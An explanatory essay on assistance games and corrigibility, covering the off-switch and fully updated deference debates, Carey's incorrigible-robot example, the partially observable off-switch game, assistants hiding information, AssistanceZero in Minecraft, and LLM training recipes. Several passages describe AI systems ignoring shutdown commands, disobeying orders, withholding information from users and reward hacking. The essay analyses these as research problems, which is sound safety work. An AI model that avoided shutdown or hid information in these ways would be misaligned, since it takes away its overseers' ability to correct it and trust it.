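A designer might try to prevent this by making the machine believe it can't learn the right function by watching people. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this would also remove the machine's reason to defer. The machine had a reason to defer only because it thought people's actions depend on which function is right, and that dependence makes their actions evidence about the function. If some uncertainty can't be resolved, the machine will average over it and behave as if it had a fixed goal.

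Richard Ngo, the alignment researcher who objected that this approach only restates the problem of specifying the right goal, goes further and calls the uncertainty a red herring. This seems right about a machine that has finished learning, but it is less convincing about one that is still learning. An assistant may never finish, because it meets a new user with a new request every few minutes.

### When the prior is wrong

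An assistant that stops deferring can harm its user if it has become confident of something false, but not if it has learned the truth. Suppose it is 95% sure that the email is a good idea, but the correct probability is still 60%. It acts at once, expecting 9.25, and gets 4 on average, when waiting would have averaged 5.6. The assistant can't detect the mistake from its own calculation, and it no longer consults the user, who could have corrected it.

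Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which the robot is uncertain about the goal θ in the right way but still can't be corrected. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates 2 + 52θ and expects either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, and the robot has no uncertainty about the formula itself, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it and whatever it believes about θ.

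A sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and the human loses 50 each time, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Her payoff can never exceed 2, so the average is negative whatever she does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates a higher expected payoff from ignoring it.

A shutdown command that the robot is hard-coded to obey does help. The human can order the safe action and, if the robot does something else, order it to shut down. She then gets 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. She loses this protection if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command is effective. Carey also considered compensating the robot for the reward it would lose by shutting down. With compensation, the robot accepts the command if avoiding it would reduce its reward even slightly, but avoids it if doing so would bring even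 a trivial gain.

The loss of 50 and the 10% error rate are invented, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not how common it would be. Carey's broader point is that people most need an off switch when other parts of the system have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior and the reward function being free of errors. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately.

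A human who tries hard to communicate can also fail if the robot starts with a mistaken prior. In the block-building game that Lazarski and Fisac use, this happens when the robot initially assigns more than two-thirds probability to the wrong shape.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies less drastic errors. In its simulations, a human gives an order in each round, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The options differ on ten features, and the human's goal is a set of weights on those features. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. With anyone else, the robot estimates the weights from the person's orders and can serve their goal better by sometimes disobeying.

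They then gave the robot a faulty list of features. When the list left out features the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the list included features she didn't care about, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the correct list, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

A robot can disobey because its list of features is too short. Suppose it knows of two features, and three options score −1 on both, 0 on both and 1 on both. No set of weights makes the middle option strictly the best. If a human orders that option for a reason outside the two features, her order will look like a mistake to the robot.

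Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period (the first ten orders in their simulations) and checks whether it would have followed each order had it come first. A robot that picks the weights that best explain the orders should nearly always follow a first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing, and the robot then keeps obeying. Carey describes a fault that this test would miss. A robot that cannot tell two actions apart will predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial, but afterwards it may perform the worse action every time, and so never shut down when shutting down is the better one.

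### What the replies assume

One defence of assistance games is that an assistant with accurate beliefs is right to stop deferring. At 95% confidence, acting yields about 0.24 more per decision than waiting, and the user gets the benefit. Few people would want the preschool car to obey the toddler. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a machine that always does what people ask is not useful and may be unsafe. It adds that machines are sometimes wrong too, so people should not always accept a machine's refusal.

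This defence assumes that the prior includes the true goal and that the assistant interprets behaviour correctly, which requires a good model of the human. MIRI wants an off switch because it expects designers to get such things wrong. The defence therefore answers the charge that assistance games are incoherent, but it doesn't show that they are safe to build.

Russell's own reply, which is about the prior, appears in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). In the post's example, a machine believes people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. It asks what the colour is, hears "red", and goes ahead. Russell objects that a machine could reach this state only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero.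 With a weak prior, the machine would start out open to many goals, act cautiously and ask permission. Even if the prior excluded the exact truth, he says, a goal that gave people 99.9% of what they would otherwise have received would probably still leave them far better off than their own unaided efforts would.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine will stop asking once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. It will then maximise the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects this average to be disastrously far from human values for any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write down. A machine with a perfect rule would do the right thing without supervision, but it still wouldn't let people edit the rule. The post concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human goals that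 nobody can correct.

The simulations by Milli and colleagues give Russell some support, since extra features did little harm. But the goals in those simulations were weights on a short list of features, and with the extra features the true goal was always among the possibilities. Carey considers Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions intractable for a realistic system. Designers would have to use approximations, which could contain the kind of error that the broad prior was meant to guard against. A broad prior over goals also doesn't protect against errors in the model of the human.

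A developer could instead limit how confident the assistant can become. With the email payoffs and a 5% error rate, a 90% ceiling would make it wait for the user every time, but it would also lower the user's payoff by 0.24 per decision whenever 95% confidence was correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated a designer building a robot for an unknown customer. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. This is discouraging for chat assistants, which have far more possible actions than any simulated robot.

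*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes a different basis for deference, in which the agent's only goal is to preserve a person's power to correct it. When that person asks for pictures of cats, the agent draws them, because ignoring even one order would reduce this power. It doesn't need to know whether the person likes cats, so learning more about the person gives it no reason to stop obeying. But it does need to know what counts as reducing someone's power, which may be hard to specify. In another example, the agent doesn't mention a passing thought about a bird because the distraction might slightly disempower the person.

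### When neither side knows everything

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. But an assistant that has read 10,000 lines of code on a user's behalf knows things the user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an assistant may do best if it sometimes acts without waiting for the user's decision, even when the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

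In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has a piece of code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
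| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the average payoff over both versions is 1. The two can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user then knows that a request means modern code, and she agrees only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

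Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, a better-informed user doesn't always get more deference. In a version of the game with three operating systems, the assistant always waited when the user knew only the first digit of her version number. When she knew the full number, it ran one type of code without asking. The average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3 because her new information made possible a better plan that involved less waiting.

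Letting the assistant send messages has equally odd effects. An assistant that can tell the user everything it has seen can always defer. But if its messages are limited, adding one more possible message can change it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

All these policies are the best available for the user as measured by the payoff function, so it isn't obvious why anyone should object to them. Garber and colleagues' reason is that the function may not capture everything a person wants, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximise it could be a problem. Their model has only one round and no penalty for asking the user, and they don't know how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

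Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an assistant that shares the user's goal would ever hide information from her. Some of their results favour assistance games over current training. Earlier work showed that RLHF can reward a model for hiding error messages, because raters prefer output that looks clean. In one of their games, an assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log she shouldn't run it, so she gets 0. With a log she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

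In other games, the best assistant does hide information. Suppose a user is choosing from a list of versions of a software package and can't tell which ones are compatible with her system. If the assistant knows but can't tell her, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list. An assistant may also hide information to learn what a user wants. If it will later have to choose between two kinds of computer for her, it may show her a false choice now to find out which kind she prefers.

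The assistant may also hide details because people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the right setting and its value, while a short summary gives only the right setting. With the summary, the user compares an average of 4 with 0. With the manual, she compares either 1 or 7 with 0, and she makes more mistakes when the gap is only 1. At one level of noise in her choices, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

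Emmons and colleagues prove that the first two reasons for hiding information disappear if the user and the assistant can freely tell each other everything they know. Chat comes closer to this than most settings, but reading takes time and people misunderstand what they read. An assistant summarising a long search has to leave most of it out, and an outsider reading the summary will struggle to tell helpful omissions from harmful ones.

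### Users without a utility function

Every argument so far assumes that a person has a utility function, U. *The Specification Trap*, first posted in December 2025, denies that U exists where values are incommensurable. It accepts that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other methods do. But an assistant in such a game can only be unsure which utility function a person has, not whether she has one at all.

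Suppose a user is deciding whether to give up a good job to live near a sick parent, and her assistant could send her resignation letter. The off-switch game requires that sending it is either better or worse for her than not sending it. If the two lives can't be ranked, max(U, 0) has no meaning and her decision can't reveal the sign of U. Most people would still want the assistant to wait for her, because the decision is hers to make. That reason is missing from the off-switch game, where the assistant waits only because she might know something it doesn't.

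Some researchers have tried to keep the framework but drop the complete ranking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game and argues that a safe agent needs both uncertainty and incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked. *The Specification Trap* objects to methods of this kind because the assistant still has to pick one option when it acts. To do that, it must use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human each time, and asking each time doesn't scale. But asking seems practical for decisions as rare as resigning from a job. The objection is stronger for an autonomous system that makes many such trade-offs without stopping.

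### How much the doubts explain

Doubts about deference probably explain only a small part of why production training doesn't use assistance games. These doubts are mainly about a machine that could prevent people from switching it off, and they matter most for agents that work for long periods with access to the systems that supervise them. Assistance games also have an everyday benefit, because an assistant that asks whether a report is for directors or engineers before editing it is useful even if its uncertainty doesn't guarantee that people could switch it off. None of the objections removes that benefit, although a bad prior or a bad model of the human would reduce it.

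The doubts may have had more effect on who argued for the idea. Alignment researchers are the people most likely to ask a laboratory to pay for safety, and Ngo has described pessimism about Russell's programme as widespread among them. A method promoted mainly for its safety will struggle to get funding if many safety specialists think it fails when it matters most.

Several of the doubts are also about how difficult the approach is to implement. Broad priors would answer many of the worries about wrong goals, but nobody knows how to compute with them at the scale of a real assistant. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* adds that the usual way of training a neural network has no natural place to put uncertainty about goals. Russell replied that this is a problem only for deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.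 Today's commercial assistants are deep learning systems, so they still face the problem. If it were easy to train an assistant to be uncertain, better questions and fewer wasted edits would be reason enough to try it, whoever is right about the off switch.

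## AssistanceZero: an assistance game solved in Minecraft

Before 2025, experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons on a small grid. Laidlaw and colleagues presented a far larger game at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. They think researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks because modelling the human and planning with a hidden goal both looked insurmountable. Earlier experiments used simulated people who found good actions by planning or learning, but real people can behave very differently. Complexity theorists showed in the 1980s that planning with a hidden goal is intractable in general.

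Intractability results are about the hardest cases, though, so a program may still be able to find a good approximate policy in a particular game. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes.

### A house only the human can see

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game puts a human and an assistant in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each of the 1,100 cells holds one of ten block types, counting air. At each step a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block or place one. Every combination of cell and block type is a separate action, and there are over 20,000 actions in total. Players have a limited reach, and usually only a small share of these actions are possible.

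The goal θ is a complete house from a collection built by participants in an earlier study, shrunk where necessary to fit. The human sees it as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant sees the blocks placed so far and which player last changed each one. The players can't talk to each other, so the assistant has to learn about the house by watching.

The reward is progress towards the blueprint. Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current state s into the house. When the state changes from s to s′, both players receive

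$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta).$$

A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1 point, whichever player makes it. If the assistant thinks there is a probability p that stone belongs in a certain cell, placing stone there earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. That is 0.6 points when p is 80%, but −0.4 when p is 30%, so in the second case the assistant does better to wait and see what the human builds next. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it, require little knowledge of the goal, while others, such as adding the final decorations, require a lot.

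There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, but the assistant can represent its belief about which one the person wants with 11,000 numbers, ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells. This is enough because the reward adds up cell by cell, so to value a placement the assistant needs only the probability of each block type in that cell. It also helps that houses are regular, since a few blocks of a wall reveal a good deal about the rest of it. Few of the goals people bring to a chat assistant split into parts that can be valued separately. Whether a paragraph belongs in a report, for example, depends on what the other paragraphs contain.

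### Why the standard algorithm learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed the human model, which turns the game into a POMDP, and tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have also used for RLHF. PPO runs many episodes and makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. It easily learned the building itself, and a policy that could see the blueprint finished 79% of the average house in three minutes and nearly all of it in ten.

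The assistant trained with PPO hardly helped when the blueprint was hidden. Early in training, most of its placements and removals are wrong and lose points, so it learns to leave blocks alone. It could do better by learning which placements become safe after which human moves, but noise in the reward makes that pattern hard to detect. The shared reward includes points from the human's actions, which the assistant affects only indirectly, and a placement that was sensible given the evidence may still turn out to be wrong. PPO has to learn both what the house probably looks like and how to act on that from this one noisy reward.

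The researchers tried several remedies, including rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training term for choosing the right block type. The table gives averages over 1,000 games with a simulated human, on houses the assistants had not seen in training. "Human actions" counts only block placements and removals.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
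|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with the block-type term | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The 7.2% was the best result from 21 combinations of settings. The worst combination scored −14.4%, meaning the assistant undid more of the house than it built.

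Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it places made learning easier, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training on this proxy reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. The assistant gets no reward for blocks the human places, so it has a reason to stop her from placing them and place them itself.

### Predicting the house, then planning

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which chooses moves by searching a tree of possible continuations. A neural network guides the search by suggesting promising moves and estimating who is winning. The search requires the position that follows each move and the reward for that move. In chess, the rules determine both, but in an assistance game the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on θ, which the assistant can't see.

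AssistanceZero therefore predicts both. A single network with a memory reads the history h of states and actions and produces four outputs, known as heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the human might take next.

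During training, the program runs 100 simulations before each of the assistant's actions. A simulation starts from the current history and picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$

Q(h, a) is the average return from earlier simulations that tried a at this point, N(h, a) is the number of those simulations, and π(a | h) comes from the policy head. The constant c controls how strongly the search favours rarely tried actions to which the policy head gives high probability. The program then samples a human action from the human-action head, computes the new state and estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals, weighted by the goal head's probabilities. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not yet simulated, then uses the value head's estimate for that history to update Q for every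 action along the path. After 100 simulations, the assistant is most likely to take the action that the search tried most often.

The network makes a new prediction for each simulated history, so the assistant's belief changes during the search. If the simulated human starts a sloping roof, the goal head updates its prediction for the cells above, and later simulated actions can use the update. The search can therefore assign some value to waiting for information. It can't assign much value to information that only helps many steps later, because the discount factor is 0.95 and a reward 14 steps away counts for about half.

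Training alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network to reduce the loss

$$\begin{aligned}L=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[&\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t^{\text{search}}\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)+\lambda_2\big(\hat V(h_t)-G_t\big)^2-\lambda_3\log\hat p(\theta\mid h_t)\\&+\lambda_4\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(\theta\mid h_t)\,\|\,\hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta\mid h_t)\big)-\lambda_5\log\hat p(a_t^H\mid h_t)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

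The λ₁ term trains the policy head to imitate the search, and the λ₂ term trains the value head to predict G_t, the discounted reward the pair went on to earn. The λ₃ and λ₅ terms reward accurate predictions of the house and of the human's next action. The λ₄ term keeps the goal head close to the predictions it first made for each situation, because otherwise it fits the most recent houses too closely. In a smaller test, removing this term reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 25% to 18%, and removing the network's memory reduced it to zero.

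The λ₃ term is possible because the training program knows the blueprint even though the assistant doesn't. After each step, the program can compare the goal head's guess for every cell with the true house, which provides much more information than the single reward PPO receives. But accurate labels don't seem to be enough by themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues also gave PPO a goal head and trained it with the same kind of loss, yet their best PPO assistant did not include it. PPO lacked a search that used the predictions to choose actions.

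After training, the assistant did just as well without the search, building 27.3% of the house when it sampled actions directly from the policy head. The network had already learned from the search how to act. A developer who used this method would therefore need to run the search during training but not each time a customer used the assistant. The finished assistant can also act without using its goal predictions, although the policy head and the goal head share most of the network.

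### Eighteen recordings of five people

To create a human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building 18 houses. In half of the recordings the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint helped.

They compared eight models of three kinds. Two were reward-maximising policies trained to build from the blueprint, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, and the PPO version approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three were networks trained to imitate the recordings, and they differed only in whether they learned from people working alone, people with a helper, or both. The remaining three used piKL, which runs a tree search starting from an imitation model's probabilities to find high-scoring actions that a person might plausibly take.

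The table compares four of the models with real people. The prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and it is lower when a model gives those actions a higher probability. The other columns show how much of the house was complete after 3, 10 and 20 minutes.

| Human model | Prediction error | 3 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
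| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If the errors are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitation model typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 15%, while the PPO model gave it about five in a million. The reward-maximising models likely predict people poorly because they build much faster than people do, and because a builder can lay the same blocks in a huge number of equally good orders and the reward doesn't favour the order people happen to choose. The imitation model learns such habits, but its small errors accumulate until it is in situations unlike any in the recordings, which probably explains why it builds so slowly. The search in piKL corrects this but makes the predictions slightly worse.

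Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. The piKL model trained on all the recordings needed 250 block placements and removals when it built alone. It needed 183 with an assistant trained with the same model, 204 with one trained with the matching imitation model, and 230 with one trained with the PPO model. Training with the PPO model, which assumes a rational human, therefore lost about 70% of the benefit.

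The loss was milder than in the bandit games of Chan and colleagues, where a robot with the wrong human model was often worse than no robot. A placed block is easier to interpret than a suggested slot machine, because a person who can see the blueprint usually places blocks correctly, in whatever order. Even so, every assistant increased the number of actions for one of the two reward-maximising builders, from 389 to between 401 and 537. Perhaps this builder is so fast that an assistant can do little to help, while its mistakes take extra actions to fix.

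The piKL model also plans as though its partner will do nothing. The simulated human may have picked up habits from the recordings with a helper, but it never plans where to place a block in order to show the assistant its goal. The assistant's policy is therefore an approximate best response to a fixed human, as in Fern's earlier model, rather than half of an optimal CIRL pair.

### Tests against imitation and with real players

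Laidlaw and colleagues then compared this assistant with one trained more like a commercial product, using a process that imitated the first two stages of language model training. For pretraining, they had a simulated human build 10,000 houses, deleted the blueprints from the records and trained a network to predict the next action. The resulting assistant works like code autocompletion, acting when it is confident of what the human would do next. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained this network further on the recordings of the experienced player helping others, and chose the best of 540 combinations of settings.

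The pretrained and fine-tuned assistants helped the simulated human little. She needed 245 placements and removals when building alone, 240 with the pretrained assistant, and 241 with the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned assistant built about 3% of the house. With AssistanceZero, she needed 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with sixteen people. They assigned each participant a different house, which none of the assistants had seen. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The researchers varied the order to balance out the effect of practice, and they didn't tell participants which assistant was which.

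On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and clearly below the expert's 4.0. They also had to place and remove significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. The sample is small, but AssistanceZero's lead over the fine-tuned assistant is much larger than the 90% margins of error, which are between 0.3 and 0.5 points.

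Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one game, it had built the stone walls one block too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the rest, though nobody had written a rule for this. Removing one block is evidence about the intended height of the wall, and an assistant that is unsure of the blueprint has a reason to use it. The theory of assistance games predicts this behaviour, at least for ordinary mistakes. The game had no off switch, so the study didn't test whether the assistant would let a person stop it.

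### What the comparison leaves out

The experiment has no RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF usually models the problem with a single agent, and that raters of language models compare conversations that differ only in the last message. The Minecraft equivalent would be comparing single actions. More than half of the assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater would struggle to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. Laidlaw and colleagues add that fine-tuning alone can bring language models close to the performance of RLHF.

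These are fair reasons not to copy the language model recipe exactly, but a different kind of RLHF was possible. In early work on RLHF in 2017, people compared short video clips of simulated robots, and raters could have compared clips of an assistant at work in the same way. The results show that training in an assistance game beat imitation in Minecraft, but without such a test they don't show that it would have beaten RLHF.

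The comparison with imitation is uneven because the fine-tuned assistant learned to help from nine recordings, while AssistanceZero practised with a simulated human for millions of steps and received the true reward. Some of AssistanceZero's advantage must come from this practice rather than from uncertainty about the goal. A fairer test would give an assistant trained on a proxy reward the same search and the same amount of practice. The comparison with PPO is more informative because both algorithms trained in the same game, but it doesn't show whether assistance games are a better objective, only which algorithm does better in one.

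The game also removes two difficulties that real assistants face. Every participant could see a complete blueprint, so nobody was unsure what they wanted or changed their mind halfway through. The form of the reward was also known. Only the blueprint was hidden from the assistant, and a training program with the blueprint could score any action exactly.

### From blocks to language

Laidlaw and colleagues designed the game so that a university laboratory could afford to use it. Their simulator runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. AssistanceZero trained for 500 rounds, each collecting 64 steps from each of 256 parallel games, for a total of about 8.2 million steps. With 100 simulations per step, that comes to roughly 820 million evaluations of the network. At test time, the search used 20 simulations per action, about the most that a GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017,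 can run in real time. The paper doesn't give the total training time. The code's documentation on PyPI, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, has commands that load an assistant from checkpoint 2,000, so the released version may have trained for more than 500 rounds.

The assistant's network has about 6 million weights, assuming each of its six main blocks has the usual two layers. On that assumption, training it took around 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, not counting the simulated human's search. Training a frontier language model takes more than 10²⁵, at least a million times as many.

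A rough calculation suggests that a large laboratory has enough compute to run a similar amount of search with a language model. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 2 × 10¹³ operations to write a 100-token reply. Replacing each of the 820 million evaluations with one such reply would take about 1.6 × 10²² operations, and simulated users and judges might multiply this several times. The total would still be a small fraction of the compute used in a frontier training run. But nobody knows whether 8 million steps would be close to enough for open conversation. And 100 sampled replies would cover a much smaller share of what an assistant could write than 100 simulations cover of the useful moves in a half-built house.

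Some of this method should carry over to language models. A developer can hide a goal from the assistant while showing it to the training program, and train the assistant to predict it. Language models already predict what people write, so they are a much better starting point for a human model than data from five Minecraft players. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version in which one language model plays the user and another judges the result. The human model remains a weak point. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects how well a trained assistant works with people.

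The goal head is harder to transfer. It works because a blueprint has a fixed number of cells, each with ten possible contents, but no such grid exists for what a person wants from a conversation. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that this kind of mismatch is why assistance games had not yet been applied to modern language model agents. Standard assistance games assume that the goal stays fixed and comes from a known set, but a shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and then rule out dairy when the assistant asks a question.

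Ma and colleagues' alternative keeps a changing list of goals in ordinary language. After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals and drops the ones that no longer fit. In one version, the model also compares sets of goals in pairs, and the program uses the results to estimate how likely each set is. They report that the method improved alignment with simulated users' wishes in shopping, household and coding tasks, but they don't claim that it finds the best policy or settles on the right goals.

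Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and interactions in natural language. Their method of weighing questions against actions looks only one exchange ahead, but it did well on simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the hidden ones, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Keeping an explicit belief about what the user wants can therefore help a language model even without AssistanceZero's training, at least with simulated users.

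Follow-up work that trains assistants has either stayed in Minecraft or changed the objective. Gensyn, a company that runs a shared computing network, announced a public Minecraft assistant in *Introducing BlockAssist*. The assistant follows the AssistanceZero set-up and retrains on recordings of its users. Gensyn promised to extend the approach to other areas.

Anca Dragan, a co-author of both the 2016 proposal and the Minecraft paper, also worked on a coding assistant described in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). It was trained to increase users' ability to make whatever changes they want, without trying to infer their goals, and to hand back control when an important decision comes up. The training needed only existing text, with no human ratings. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the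 time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. Like AssistanceZero, it leaves some decisions to the user, but its developers didn't need a list of possible goals or a reward for each one.

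## What published training recipes optimise, and the reasons they give

AssistanceZero was a university project with a small network. Companies that train large language models have also published their recipes, and they sometimes explain why they chose one method over another. The recipes are most complete for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Less has been published about closed models, although OpenAI outlined its reward signals after a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The companies explain how they chose between proxy rewards, and between ways of optimising them, but they don't compare proxy rewards with assistance games. Their reasons still matter here because training with assistance games would have to meet the same practical demands.

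### Meta's cheaper use of preferences

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a recipe based largely on human comparisons of responses. Meta fitted a reward model to the comparisons, used it to pick good responses, and fine-tuned the language model on those. It then trained the model on recent comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a reward model.

DPO works because every policy is the best possible policy for some reward, given the penalty for moving away from the starting model. As *PILAF* (2025) explains, the policy's own probabilities reveal that reward:

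$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A response that training has made twice as likely as it was under the starting model has an implied reward of β ln 2, or about 0.07 with Meta's β of 0.1. DPO adjusts the policy to widen the gap between the implied rewards of the response people preferred and the one they rejected.

Meta had also tried reinforcement learning methods such as PPO, the algorithm that failed in the Minecraft game. Meta reports that DPO used less computing power on its large models and gave better results, most clearly on benchmarks that test how well a model follows instructions. DPO needs less compute partly because it learns from responses that already exist. An assistance game can't reduce compute this way, because the assistant has to act, see what the user does and act again.

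### DeepSeek's case against learned rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest reasons for avoiding reward models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to a pretrained network. Training gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

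DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Reward hacking means finding outputs that score well without being good. DeepSeek also said that retraining a reward model takes substantial computation and complicates the pipeline.

The scale of training helps explain both concerns. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers. At five minutes per answer, a person would need about 220 working years to mark them all. A reward model can mark them quickly, but training on millions of answers can reinforce those it wrongly scores highly. Google averaged several reward models when training its Gemma models to try to limit the harm from such errors. DeepSeek avoided the problem wherever a program could check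 the answer.

DeepSeek couldn't do this for everything, because the final R1 model also had to write, edit and hold a conversation. For such requests it trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek said that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and called scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

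An AI judge, DeepSeek-V3, provided the data for the helpfulness model by comparing each pair of responses four times in random order. It was instructed that when a request is ambiguous, asking for clarification is more helpful than answering on the basis of assumptions. R1's training may therefore have rewarded some clarifying questions, a partial exception to the argument by Laidlaw and colleagues that rating single responses discourages them. But, as in other single-turn training, the judge never saw what the user's reply led to.

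DeepSeek also asked for fine-tuning examples whose reasoning starts with who the users are and what they need, including needs they haven't mentioned. Nearly all of the roughly 800,000 examples consist of one request and one response, though, which DeepSeek says may limit R1's ability in longer conversations.

### Which networks PPO needs and GRPO removes

PPO usually uses four networks. The policy, the reward model and the starting model (here called the reference model) all appear in the RLHF objective. The fourth, a value model, predicts the finished response's reward from a partly written response. PPO uses this prediction to judge whether a response turned out better or worse than expected.

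The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and R1's reward model has the same architecture as R1, which has 671 billion weights. The table shows how many weights each method would need at that size.

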